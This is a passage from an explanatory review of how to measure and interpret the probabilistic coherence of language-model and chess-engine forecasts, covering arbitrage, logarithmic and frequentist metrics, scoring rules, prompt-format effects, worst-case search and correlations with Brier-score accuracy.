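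The score grows roughly with the square of the mismatch, so small inconsistencies add little to it. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score only 0.0001, a hundredth of the score for 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failing a tuple at 0.01. They describe this value as a choice they had to make, and it doesn't follow from the theory.

### Allowing for random variation

Their second measure, the frequentist metric, tests whether a mismatch is too big to be chance. An ideal forecaster could simulate the world n times and report how often each event happened. If it ran a separate batch of simulations for each question, its answers would vary a little, and its probabilities for an event and its negation would rarely sum to exactly one. Its estimates for an event with true probability p would have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Paleka and colleagues set n at 400, so an estimate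 near 60% typically varies by about 2.4 percentage points.

For negation, they divide the mismatch by the variation that the stated probabilities would lead one to expect:

v = |f(P) + f(not P) − 1| / √( f(P)(1 − f(P)) + f(not P)(1 − f(not P)) + 0.001 ).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1. A tuple fails if v exceeds 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for the ideal forecaster with 400 simulations. That forecaster would fail about one in a hundred negation checks by chance. The two 60% answers about the bill give 0.288, or nearly six standard deviations. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 give 0.128 and just pass. They also score below 0.01 on the logarithmic measure, because the researchers chose settings that make the two thresholds agree in simple cases.

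The 400 simulations reflect an assumption about how much noise to tolerate. Paleka and colleagues leave estimating how much a particular model's answers vary to future work. A model that gives identical answers every time would therefore get the same allowance as an erratic one, although none of its incoherence would be due to chance. An examiner who can repeat queries can instead average several answers to each question before scoring them. Under the linear program, the score of the averaged answers is never worse than the average score of the separate runs, and it may be much better. For example, a forecaster who says 60/60 in one run and 40/40 in the next scores 0.10 both times, but the averaged answers are 50/50, which scores zero.

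### Choosing a measure

The three measures rank the same answers differently:

| Event and its negation | Linear program | Logarithmic market | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 50% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.288 |
| 89% and 1% | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The linear program is the best choice when the examiner can list every outcome that a set of questions distinguishes. It tests all the answers together, and its score is a minimum error in percentage points, which is easy to explain to someone relying on the forecasts. But as Andrews and Sarkar define it, it covers only unconditional events and counts an error from 1% to 11% the same as one from 50% to 60%.

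The logarithmic score suits a mixed collection of checks because it measures them all in the same unit, so an examiner can add them up. It is also the score to use when small probabilities matter. But a few extreme answers can dominate the average. A forecaster who gives 99% to both an event and its negation scores about 3.2, more than 300 times the threshold for a pair, and one who gives 100% to both scores infinity. The examiner should therefore report the share of tuples that fail alongside the average.

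The frequentist metric is most useful for deciding which tuples to count as failures when a forecaster's answers are noisy. It is less useful for describing the size of the error, since a value of 0.3 has no simple meaning in money or percentage points.

### What repairing the answers guarantees

An examiner who finds incoherent answers can replace them with nearby coherent ones, and this brings a small gain in accuracy that doesn't depend on what happens. The forecaster's two 60% answers have a summed squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the bill passes. If the examiner moves both to 50%, the sum becomes 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, again in either case. (The Brier score is the mean over the two questions, so it falls from 0.26 to 0.25.)

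De Finetti studied this effect for squared error, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score from stating the probability it believes. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.2425 for saying 65%. Under any continuous proper rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in all possible outcomes. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in all of them. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports that others have since extended the result to rules that aren't just sums of a score for each event, and shows that a condition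 weaker than continuity is enough.

The proof for squared error uses the geometric picture again. The summed error is the squared distance from the forecast to the point that represents what happened, either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The coherent forecast nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer than the original forecast to both possible outcomes. The gain is always at least the squared distance between the old forecast and the repaired one, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 here. The logarithmic market score is the same kind of gain, and its value of 0.041 for the bill equals the improvement in the total logarithmic score from moving to 50/50.

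It matters that the scoring rule is proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between probability and outcome, the original answers would receive a total penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and the repaired ones 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the repair would not reduce the penalty. But that rule is a poor way to score forecasts anyway, because someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a lower penalty from saying 65%.

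The guaranteed gain is also small. In the bill example, no pair of answers could guarantee a gain of more than 0.02, because for any pair the errors in the two outcomes average at least 0.50. A forecaster who knew enough about the parliament to say 90/10 would have an error of only 0.02 if the bill passed, compared with 0.50 after the repair. Keeping the first answer and correcting only the second, to give 60/40, cuts the error to 0.32 if the bill passes but raises it to 0.72 if it fails, so an examiner who did this would be betting that the first answer was the better one.

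The guarantee also does not apply to each answer separately. If the bill passes, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the repair reduces the total only because the error on the second falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who asked only whether the bill would pass would have been better off with the original 60%. This matters for turning the repair into a working forecaster, as Paleka and colleagues tried to do, because users usually want the answer to one question.

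### The objection that a model never bets

Betting losses may seem an odd way to judge a language model, which has no money and accepts no wagers. Philosophers have made the same objection about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet, and may never meet a clever bookmaker anyway. Alan Hájek adds that the same prices also guarantee the person a gain if each bet is made in the opposite direction. For example, a forecaster that sold its own half tickets on the bill at 60 cents to the dollar would make the 10 cents itself. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that Dutch book arguments link beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly relevant to what it is reasonable to believe.

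These are good objections to the claim that incoherence is irrational because it costs money, but they are much weaker against using Dutch books as a measure. Andrews and Sarkar describe their profits as measures of incoherence rather than financial returns, and the distance formula gives the same number without mentioning bets. The accuracy result doesn't need bets either, since an incoherent model that never bets still gives answers with a larger total error than necessary, whatever happens. This reply assumes that a proper scoring rule is the right way to measure error, but people who evaluate forecasts nearly always assume that too.

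People who rely on the model's answers may also end up placing the losing bets themselves. Suppose two departments of a company consult the same model about the bill. One would lose $1 million if the bill passes. It gets a 60% estimate for passage, so it pays $600,000 for full insurance, which looks fair. The other would lose $1 million if the bill fails. It gets a 60% estimate for failure and also pays $600,000. The company has now spent $1.2 million to insure against losses that can only come to $1 million.

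A Dutch book combines bets with a single person, but a model may answer each question in a separate conversation and under different instructions, so its answers may not all belong to one forecaster. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews and Sarkar also note that stated probabilities may not reflect what a model "believes" in any meaningful sense. The score doesn't depend on this, because it measures only the answers, which are what people act on.

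Strict coherence can also be too demanding. Mathematics determines whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even, so a fully coherent forecaster would have to answer 0% or 100%. But nobody can work the digit out, so 50% is the sensible answer. If the examiner lists both "even" and "odd" as possible outcomes, the linear program gives a score of zero to a forecaster who assigns 50% to each. The problem returns when the examiner tests a logical connection that is very hard to see, such as one between two mathematical statements that experts took years to prove equivalent. Assigning the two statements different probabilities means at least one probability is wrong, but a forecaster could do so after weighing the available evidence sensibly.

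## Asking the questions so that failures show

How incoherent a model appears depends on how the examiner asks the questions. Andrews and Sarkar asked one model the same 14 questions about stock returns in many different ways. Asking all 14 at once removed almost all the incoherence, while adding an irrelevant remark to each question could raise it about tenfold.

### One question per session

Andrews and Sarkar's sample contains 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a trading day between August 15 and December 23, 2025. For each question, the model sees the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and gives the probability of a single event, such as the next day's return falling in the lowest of the four bins. Each question goes to a new session, so the model can't see its earlier answers. They chose this format to imitate a service that answers questions from different users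 in separate sessions.

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI released it on August 5, 2025, before any day in the sample, so it could hardly have learned the outcomes in training. It usually answered each question five times. Another 14 models answered the basic questions once each, which brought the total to 365,100 requests.

Using the linear program, Andrews and Sarkar found an average arbitrage profit of 0.002067 in the basic format. On average, then, at least one of the 14 answers was off by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly 40 times what rounding could explain. Few people would care about an error of that size, but the profit reached 0.01, or one percentage point, on six of the 100 stock-days. It averaged between 0.007 and 0.008 when the questions concerned a single day two, five or ten years ahead.

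The choice of questions matters even when their number stays the same. Suppose a model gives stock A a 20% chance of landing in its lowest bin. Stock B must land in one of its own four bins, so the chances of A's lowest bin combined with each of B's bins must add up to 20%. If the model gives each of these four combinations 6%, the total is 24%, which is a violation. An examiner who asked about only three of them would get a total of 18% and miss the violation.

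Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that complete a sum of this kind with sets of eight that don't. The complete sets yielded 0.00097 more arbitrage profit when the questions linked two stocks, and 0.0021 more when they linked two days. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit of its tests, which check statements only in pairs.

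### Extra information and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt. Coherence improved when they added a count of how many of the 60 past returns fell in each bin. It got much worse when they told the model to do the counting itself and then adjust the result using its judgment. This is probably because the ready-made count gives every session the same starting numbers, while a model using its judgment can adjust them differently each time. Naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less coherent.

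They then inserted one of seven short notes from the person asking. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, including one about having had coffee that morning and another that read "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but added, "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

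A stray number could do this. Suppose a model would normally give an event 30% and its negation 70%, and the note pulls each answer a quarter of the way towards 70%. The first answer rises to 40% and the second stays at 70%, so they sum to 110% and the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

The same note accompanies all 14 questions, so the answers should be consistent with one another even if the note is relevant. A person who feels optimistic about a stock may know something, and a forecaster who takes the note as good news should raise the chance of a gain and lower the chance of a loss by matching amounts. A test that only compared answers with and without the note could count a reasonable change as a failure.

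Tidy prompts can therefore make a model look more coherent than it will be when people send it chatty messages. Andrews and Sarkar tried the notes on only one model and one subject, so it is uncertain how far this applies to other systems.

### Questions asked together

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one request, its arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what remained. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but less. Pairing events with a looser logical connection made coherence worse, so the improvement doesn't come simply from asking several questions at once.

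A model can pass a coherence check when the questions are asked together even if its answers to the same questions asked separately don't cohere. This is because each part of a language model's reply depends on what it has already written. Of the 14 events, four are single bins and ten are combinations of bins, so a model that sees the whole list can choose four probabilities that sum to 100% and get the other ten by addition. For example, if it gives the two middle bins 30% and 35%, it can write 65% for the event that covers both. If a user asks only about that event in a separate session, the model has no earlier figures to add and might answer 72%. The joint test shows that the model can keep a list of numbers consistent, which is of little use to someone who asks about only one event.

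Asking related questions together can also make the answers more consistent with one another but less faithful to the evidence. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models two points on an unknown curve and a partial description of the curve's type, then asked for its height at other places, either in separate requests or all in one. The joint answers were more consistent with one another, but they fit the two known points less closely and matched the stated type of curve less often. Lei and Cooper attribute this to early errors carrying over into later values. Warning the models that the two points did not settle the curve's shape widened the range of the separate answers, as it should have, but had much less effect on the joint ones. The models were asked to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and a model that reasons first may do better.

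Some models are very good at noticing contradictions in front of them. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory statements about where objects lay on a fictional map. The models had to work out how two of the objects were related or point out that the statements conflicted. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, recognised the contradiction in 98.95% of 380 cases, but GPT-4o did so in only 15%. A model like o4-mini can remove contradictions from answers it gives together, but not from answers it gives in separate sessions, because it never sees those side by side.

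The examiner should therefore ask questions the way users will. If an analyst will ask the model a long list of related questions in one conversation, the examiner should use a joint test. If different people will ask one question each, the examiner should put each question in a separate session. Running both tests is also informative, because a model that fails only the separate test can apply the rules of probability when it sees the related questions together but doesn't reliably do so otherwise.

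### Telling incoherence from random variation

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and two answers may conflict only by chance. The simplest way to check for this is to repeat the question word for word and see how much the answers vary.

Fluri and colleagues ran this control on GPT-3.5-turbo. When they asked about an event in four wordings, the highest and lowest answers differed by more than 20 percentage points for about 30% of events. When they asked the identical question four times, only 6% of events had a gap that large. Chance therefore explains less than a fifth of the large gaps. Each answer was the median of several runs, which had already removed some of the randomness.

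Andrews and Sarkar reached a similar conclusion about GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model than GPT-3.5-turbo, which dates from 2023. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five passes, so averaging the passes reduced its incoherence only modestly. If a model assigns 60% to both an event and its negation every time, averaging leaves the incoherence unchanged.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) measures the two effects separately. The study used three small open models as members of simulated groups. Each model read a claim, such as "the token is red", along with its own previous probability, its neighbours' probabilities and, in some cases, evidence. In a separate request, it read the opposite claim, "the token is blue", with every probability p in the prompt changed to 1 − p. Every token was either red or blue, so the two answers should sum to one.

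Let X be the answer to the original request and Y the answer to the reversed one. If the examiner repeats both requests many times, two gaps can be calculated:

gap between averages = |mean of X + mean of Y − 1|

gap between single answers = mean of |X + Y − 1| over all pairs of answers.

The gap between averages can never be larger than the average gap between single answers. Suppose a model answers each request with 20% or 80%, at random and equally often. Both averages are 50%, so the gap between averages is zero, and all of the model's inconsistency is random. But half the time the two answers are both 20% or both 80%. Their sum is then 0.6 away from 1, so the gap between single answers is 0.3.

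Randomness explains little of the inconsistency in the models that Imel and Qi tested, based on 80 answers to each request. With evidence in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B's gap between answers to a claim and its reversal was 0.168 for averages and 0.184 for single answers. Qwen3-4B gave 80 identical answers to every such request, so its two gaps were the same. Reversing a claim changed the answers two to ten times as much as rewording it without reversing it, so general sensitivity to wording does not explain the gap either. These models have only three or four billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

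Too few repeats can make random variation look like incoherence. A model that answers 20% or 80% at random has no gap between its true averages on related questions, but an examiner who asks each question five times will typically find a gap of about 0.15. With 80 repeats, the typical gap falls to about 0.04. To estimate how much variation to expect from chance, the examiner can split the repeated answers to one question into two halves and compare their averages, since any difference between the halves is due to chance. A gap between related questions is good evidence of incoherence only if it is clearly larger than the difference between the halves.

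The examiner should also work out how far each pair's sum is from one before averaging across pairs, because sums above and below one partly cancel in a plain average. On 48 real fact-checking claims, Qwen3-4B's paired answers summed to about 1.19 on average, an excess of 0.19, but their average distance from one was 0.33.

When each version of a question is asked only once, the cause of a difference between the answers remains uncertain. Hu and colleagues gave six language models the same chess positions in standard notation and in plain English. The share of positions whose two evaluations were within three pawns of each other ranged from 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 97.4% for GPT-5.1. But each model evaluated each version only once, so Hu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the format from variation between calls.

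A random contradiction is still a fault. Fluri and colleagues argue that a system whose answers conflict by chance alone should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions, and someone who asks a question once gets a single answer, not an average. The gap between single answers therefore better reflects the inconsistency that person will encounter. Comparing averages shows how much inconsistency would remain with more sampling.

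### Rare failures in chess engines

Repeating questions does little to find errors that occur once in thousands of positions. Chess engines are the best place to study such errors, because they are already superhuman and the rules of chess supply exact relations to test. Fluri and colleagues tested four relations on Leela Chess Zero, including two not yet described here. The first is that if White and Black swap positions, their prospects should swap too. The second is that the engine's rating of the position should stay nearly the same after it plays the move it recommends, because the rating is supposed to assume the best play by both sides. The second relation allows a small drift as the game nears its end, of about 0.02 when 50 turns remain.

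The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's ratings, which run from −1 to 1, differed by more than each threshold.

| Relation | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
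| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela fails the rotation and reflection test on one position in five or one in 5,000, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. The rows are not quite comparable, because Fluri and colleagues transformed each pawnless position in seven ways and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail.

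How much a relation reveals can depend on the engine. Exchanging the sides produced a gap above 0.05 in only 0.4% of positions for Leela, but in 25% for the version of Stockfish that uses a neural network. Part of this difference comes from how the engines express their ratings. Stockfish rates a position as a certain win when it is merely very confident, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate.

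More search makes the engines more consistent, but slowly. When Leela examined only one position before giving a rating, playing its recommended move shifted the rating by more than 0.05 in 53.9% of cases. This fell to 19.5% with 400 positions and 6.5% with 3,200. The last step used eight times as much search and cut these failures by a factor of three. If that trend continued, cutting them by another factor of ten would take about 80 times as much search. Shifts above 0.25 fell faster, from 0.2% to 0.03% of cases, as search increased from 400 to 3,200 positions.

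The amount of search can affect consistency more than playing strength does. Fluri and colleagues compared two versions of Stockfish, one using a neural network and the other using evaluation rules written by experts. To play about as well as Leela, the neural version had to search about 81,000 positions per rating and the rule-based version 4.1 million. Rotating or reflecting the board then changed the rating by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of positions for the neural version but only 0.4% for the rule-based one, a difference an examiner would not have expected from their similar playing strength. When the researchers limited the rule-based version to 81,000 positions as well, its failure rate rose to 6.9%.

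Martin and colleagues add that Stockfish may violate a relation at some search depths but not others, and that the tests are less effective on realistic positions. An examiner should therefore try several settings, including the one people will use, and state which positions the failure rate covers.

### Searching for the worst cases

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. In about one in 10,000 positions with only one legal move, playing that move shifted Leela's rating by more than 0.5. An examiner who tried 1,000 such positions at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of these errors, and would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

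Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It begins with 1,000 random positions without pawns and measures how much Leela's rating of each changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It favours the positions with the largest changes and combines them in pairs by exchanging some of their pieces. It then makes a small random change to each new position, such as moving a piece to an empty square. After at most 20 rounds, it starts again with a new set. They ran the algorithm three times and had it examine 50,000 positions, as many as in a random search, with Leela searching 1,600 positions per rating.

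| Difference in rating | Random search | Genetic search (range of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic search found fewer small gaps than the random search but many more large ones. In the first run, 0.09% of the positions had a gap above 0.75, nine times the rate in the random search. The second run also found a gap above 1, larger than any the random search found.

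The failure rates from the genetic search don't show how often Leela fails in ordinary use, because the algorithm is designed to stay close to positions that have already caused trouble. Many of the failures it finds may be near-copies of one another. Examiners need a random sample of realistic cases to estimate how often a system fails, and should use a search to find out how badly it can fail. They should report the two figures separately.

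An examiner who can see inside a system may find failures without a long search. In one of two legal tests, Fluri and colleagues trained a language model to predict from a list of facts whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each case, checked by hand that its meaning had not changed, and compared the predictions for 500 cases. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction changed only if the model's original probability of a violation was close to 50%. They then used the model's internal calculations to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that one instead. This reversed half of its predictions of "no violation", but only 7% of its predictions of a violation. If they had only reworded random facts, they would have concluded that the model was very consistent.

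The other legal test, on bail decisions, found clear errors without any search. In 78 of 1,560 cases, or 5%, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record. The model was much more consistent here than on forecasting questions. Fluri and colleagues suggest that because each case has few features, a model can easily follow a simple rule, which can be consistent without being legally sound. Both legal tests used models that are now old, but newer models are still not fully coherent. All 15 that Andrews and Sarkar tested in 2026 had arbitrage profits above zero.

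Fluri and colleagues expect that as systems improve, their inconsistencies may become so rare that only a directed search can find them. Most later tests have not used such a search. Hu and colleagues, Imel and Qi, and Andrews and Sarkar all used questions they had fixed in advance, so their results may understate how badly the models can fail.

Searching for failures is also riskier with language than with chess. Rotating a pawnless position never changes its value, but rewording a question can change its meaning, so a search for large gaps between answers will pick out faulty rewordings along with the system's real errors.

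An examiner could avoid this by keeping the 14 stock questions fixed and searching for the irrelevant note that produces the highest arbitrage profit. As long as every question comes with the same note, the relations among the questions hold whatever the note contains, so each violation would be a real error.

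## Whether coherent forecasters are also accurate

Language models that make more coherent forecasts also tend to make more accurate ones. The correlation is strong in some tests and absent in others, and each test has compared only about a dozen models. Coherence is much weaker evidence that any particular forecast is right than that a model is accurate overall.

### How often language models fail

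In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four relations. The table gives the share of question tuples on which each model's answers contained a "strong" violation.

| Check | Tuples | Strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | The two answers miss a sum of 100% by more than 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | Answers to four wordings span more than 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
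| Monotonicity | 50 | Five predictions are well out of order (one swap of neighbouring years does not count) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | The two products differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The threshold for a strong violation differs between checks, so Bayes' rule is not necessarily the hardest relation. Comparing the two models on the same check is more reliable. GPT-4 had about four-fifths fewer strong violations than GPT-3.5-turbo on negation, but only a seventh fewer on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that more complex checks may keep exposing errors after models learn to pass simple ones.

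Paleka and colleagues tested o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024. On questions from forecasting sites, it failed 58% of negation tuples, 56% of paraphrases and 65% of AndOr tuples. It failed least often on And (24%) and Consequence (27%), which only require answers to stay within bounds, but it failed Or, which also tests bounds, 48% of the time. Results on news questions were similar, except that failures rose from 41% to 66% on Cond and from 30% to 54% on CondCond. These rates don't show that o1-mini forecasts worse than GPT-4, because Fluri and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, allowed larger mismatches and used the median of several answers.

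Newer models still give contradictory forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, along with negations and other related questions. The squared gap between 100% and the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation averaged 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points. For complete sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, the equivalent gap was about 47 points. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so most gaps were probably smaller than these figures. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers read 150 of the question groups and found no errors. But GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question and may have found different evidence each time.

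*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a paper on the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reports more encouraging results. Most models did very well on two consistency measures, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply one another in sequence, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $220,000 and above $200,000. Prophet Arena groups these outcomes under a single event, so the models could probably see them side by side, which makes consistency much easier.

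### Correlations with the Brier score

Paleka and colleagues also checked whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate, using questions with known outcomes. They built their forecasters from eight models, running some both with and without written reasoning. Their plots show 14 forecasters for questions from forecasting sites and 12 for news questions.

The table gives the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. "Market" is the logarithmic market score.

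| Check | Sites, market | News, market | Sites, frequentist | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
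| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

These figures are imprecise because there are so few forecasters. If the forecasters were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.76 to 0.97 for the 0.92, and −0.77 to 0.27 for the −0.36. The second interval includes zero, so the more consistent forecasters on that check may not really have been less accurate. The interval for the combined result of 0.49 also includes zero. The true uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest, because several forecasters share a model.

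The strongest of 40 correlations is also likely to be an overestimate. The result for conditional questions is more convincing, because Cond and CondCond both correlated at 0.69 or above on each set of questions and under each measure.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between coherence and accuracy in their stock-return test, which covered newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. When they ranked 15 models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore tell which model was more coherent in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, but which was more accurate in only 32. Where the two rankings agree, comparing models by coherence takes far less data than comparing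 them by accuracy.

The Brier scores span a narrow range because nobody can predict the next day's stock returns very well. If the returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often they fell in each bin would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 questions. The models' scores lie close to that figure on either side, so the models probably differed mainly in how well they turned 60 past returns into sensible frequencies. A model that does this badly will be both incoherent and inaccurate, which would explain the high correlation. Accuracy on elections or wars depends much more on knowledge of the world, so coherence may be a poorer guide to it there.

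### Why the correlation may not carry over

More capable models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their results with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Those error rates had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with the Brier score (0.62 and 0.85 on the first set, 0.49 and 0.66 on the second), but with 12 or 14 forecasters the differences could be due to chance.

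If general ability explains the correlation, an examiner can use consistency to rank models of different ability, but making a model more consistent will not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

They cautiously left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as a small Llama model answering without written reasoning, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger. However, their sample had no forecaster that was consistent but uninformative. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would get a Brier score of exactly 0.25 and a perfect result on seven of the ten checks, so adding it would have weakened the correlation on those checks.

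Several of the models Andrews and Sarkar tested had training data more recent than the stock returns, so they may have seen the outcomes. A model that remembered every outcome would answer 0% or 100% each time and be perfectly coherent and perfectly accurate, which would inflate the correlation. Memorization probably had little effect, because the questions did not name the stock, and even the best Brier score was close to what a forecaster could get from frequencies alone. The 15 models are also not independent, since five are versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6 and two of GPT-OSS.

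Both studies compare whole forecasters, and a correlation between forecasters may not hold among the forecasts of a single one. Suppose model A's probabilities for an event and its negation miss summing to 100% by 2 points on average, and model B's miss by 20. A's Brier score is 0.15 and B's is 0.20, and lower is better, so the more coherent model is also more accurate. But A's worst forecasts may be its most coherent ones, such as giving one candidate 95% and everyone else combined 5% in an election that the candidate lost. The comparison therefore helps in choosing between A and B, but not in deciding which of A's forecasts to trust.

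The pattern also may not hold for future systems. Chess already has an exception. Fluri and colleagues matched two versions of Stockfish for playing strength and found that they had very different failure rates when the board was rotated or reflected.

### Why some checks carry more signal

A forecaster can misread the evidence or make a mistake when turning its view into a number. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance that a ceasefire will hold. One forecaster misreads it and answers 80%, then 20% for the negation. Another answers 55% to both questions. Only the first passes the negation check, although it is 30 points off on each question and the second is only five points off.

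The negation check therefore detects slips but not a misreading that affects both answers. It also gives a rough idea of how much the slips matter. If the slips on the two questions are independent, average out to zero and have the same variance, σ², then

average squared mismatch = 2σ²

increase in the Brier score caused by slips = σ².

In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1's average squared mismatch was 0.047, so slips accounted for about 0.023, or 15%, of its Brier score of 0.152. The other 85% came from misread or missing evidence and from the unpredictability of the events, neither of which the negation check can detect.

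In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models with five scoring rules. The models differed less in overall accuracy than in the mix of bias, information and noise behind it. Two forecasters with the same Brier score could therefore get very different results on the negation check if one is noisy and the other is biased.

Conditional questions can also expose a lack of information. A forecaster who knows little tends to stay close to 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 10% for P and 20% for Q given P, and therefore 2% for both. A timid forecaster that moves each estimate halfway to 50% answers 30%, 35% and 26%. Given its first two answers, the Cond relation requires 0.30 × 0.35, or 10.5%, for both events, so its answer of 26% is off by more than 15 points. It still passes the negation check, because its answers for P and not-P are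 30% and 70%, which add up to 100%.

After the same adjustment, Paraphrase and AndOr still hold and ExpEvidence nearly holds, because these relations add or average probabilities. Cond and CondCond fail because they multiply probabilities, and But fails because one side of its equation has two probabilities and the other has one. This pattern fits the correlations fairly well. Cond, CondCond and But correlated with accuracy at 0.63 or above in 11 of their 12 results, while AndOr's correlation was never above 0.25.

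The And check is an exception, because the timid forecaster would pass it, yet results on it still correlated with accuracy at 0.54 to 0.72. A forecaster can fail the upper bound only by rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts, and weaker models may be more prone to this basic mistake. Paleka and colleagues' data don't show whether that explains the correlation.

### Evidence from human forecasters

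Research on people is older and also mixed. The evidence that coherent forecasters are more accurate comes mostly from coherence weighting, a method of combining forecasts. The organiser asks each person several related questions, measures how badly the answers conflict, and gives the more coherent people more weight in the average. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) extended earlier work on this method.

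Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 70% and 30%, and give its negation 20%, 35% and 95%. The first person's two forecasts add up to 100%, so they are coherent, while the second's add up to 105% and the third's to 125%. The plain average for the event is 60%, but it rises to about 71% if the third person gets a fifth of the weight of each of the others. Weighting people by coherence in this way requires no record of their past accuracy, which makes it attractive for new subjects. But it improves the forecast only if people who contradict themselves also tend to know less.

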